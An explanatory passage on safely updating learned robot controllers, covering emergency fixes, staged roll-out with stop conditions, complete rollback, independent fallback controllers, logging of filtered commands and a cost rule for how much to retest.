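A developer who finds a dangerous fault may not have time for the usual tests before releasing a fix. In safety-case templates written for Britain's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out that leaving a critical flaw in place can be riskier than updating, so developers should examine both options.

A quick test can't show that the fixed version is safer overall. Suppose the fault causes a harmful contact once in 200 tasks. Even after 100 trials of the fix with no harmful contact, a rate of 3% would still be plausible, which is six times worse. It is usually better to restrict the robot first, by suspending the affected task or keeping people out of reach. The developer can then test the fix in the scenes that trigger the fault. The old version fails often in those scenes, so a few dozen trials can show an improvement.

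The rules for emergencies should also be written in advance. They should name who can approve a fix and set a deadline for it to pass the full tests. If the fix misses that deadline, the robots go back to restricted operation.

### Staged release, rollback and stop conditions

Even a careful test can miss a rare fault. If a new version causes harmful contact once in 1,000 tasks, there is a 74% chance that none will occur in a 300-trial test. A fleet of 200 robots, each doing 30 tasks an hour, would have about six harmful contacts in the first hour, while a single robot would have about one every 33 hours.

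Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest limited deployment and staged roll-out. *Who Improves the Robot?* treats release as a separate authorization that names the permitted conditions and safeguards, and includes restricted trials that collect evidence. A plan might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Who is exposed | Move on after |
|---|---|---|
| The new version computes commands while the old one moves the arm | Nobody new | 1,000 tasks with no software crash or command outside the limits |
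| One robot runs the new version | Nobody within reach | 3,000 tasks with no harmful contact |
| Five robots run it | Trained staff | 15,000 tasks within the stop conditions |
| The whole fleet runs it | Everyone on site | Monitoring continues |

The first stage can reveal crashes and wild commands but not their consequences, because the old version still moves the robot and each new image follows from that movement. In the second stage, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks has a 95% chance of appearing at least once if the single robot's tasks are typical of the fleet's.

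Stop conditions should trigger before an injury occurs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists repeated replanning, frequent use of a safety filter and more frequent interventions as signs of a shrinking margin. Each condition needs a signal, a limit, a response with a deadline, and a person responsible for it. For example, if the old version averaged five interventions per 1,000 tasks, the limit could be 13. If the true rate has not changed, the count would reach that limit by chance in only about one in 500 periods of 1,000 tasks. An unusually low count is also worth checking, because the monitor may have stopped raising alarms. The response depends on what the robot is doing, since an arm holding something hazardous may need to put it down before stopping.

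A stage with no recorded harm is limited evidence of safety. According to the same framework, the absence may reflect light use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

Rollback has to restore a complete tested combination of weights, statistics, detector, threshold and hardware. In the warehouse example, reloading the old weights would not move the camera back, so the robot would run a combination that nobody had tested. The developer could release the camera change separately or test the old weights with the new camera position in advance. It also makes sense to rehearse the rollback on one robot before the update reaches the rest.

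Some protection should not depend on either version of the policy. Zheng and colleagues recommend a simple, separately verified controller that takes over when a monitor detects that the learned controller has left its limits. The evidence for the simple controller can remain valid after the weights change, but the evidence for the monitor may not. *Physical AI* therefore calls for release tests of the updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback.

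Logs from a staged release can also introduce errors into later training. If a filter replaces a dangerous command, the log has to record both the proposed command and the one the robot carried out. *Towards Safe World Models* explains that a model trained on the proposed command and the actual result would learn to attribute that result to a command the robot never carried out. This conclusion is based on how the data are produced, not on a measured failure of a deployed robot.

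### How much to retest

Repeating every test after every change is simple and can catch dependencies that nobody recorded, but it uses robot time and produces false alarms. If 40 tests cover things the update did not affect, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is an 87% chance that at least one will fail. Long test programmes also delay safety fixes and encourage developers to combine many changes in one release, which makes faults harder to trace.

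For a single test, a rough rule is to run it when

$$C < p\,q\,L$$

where $C$ is the cost of the test, $p$ the chance that the update broke what it measures, $q$ the chance that the test would detect the fault, and $L$ the cost of releasing it. Suppose $L$ is €1 million and $q$ is 0.8. After fine-tuning, hazard tests with $p$ at 5% are worth up to €40,000. Repeating the force measurements on unchanged hardware, with $p$ at 0.01%, is worth about €80.

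This rule is weak because developers rarely know $p$ for a new kind of update, and because no sum of money fully represents an injury. There is also no good evidence on how much testing a traced safety case saves. Cheng et al., Sorokin et al. and Salay et al. demonstrated their methods on examples but did not measure the savings or count the faults that selective testing missed.

For these reasons, the first few updates to a policy should get nearly the full set of tests, even where the table allows fewer. If these tests keep confirming the evidence marked as surviving, the developer has grounds to test less. A full retest would still be worthwhile at regular intervals, say every sixth release, and whenever a task's success rate comes close to the fixed minimum.
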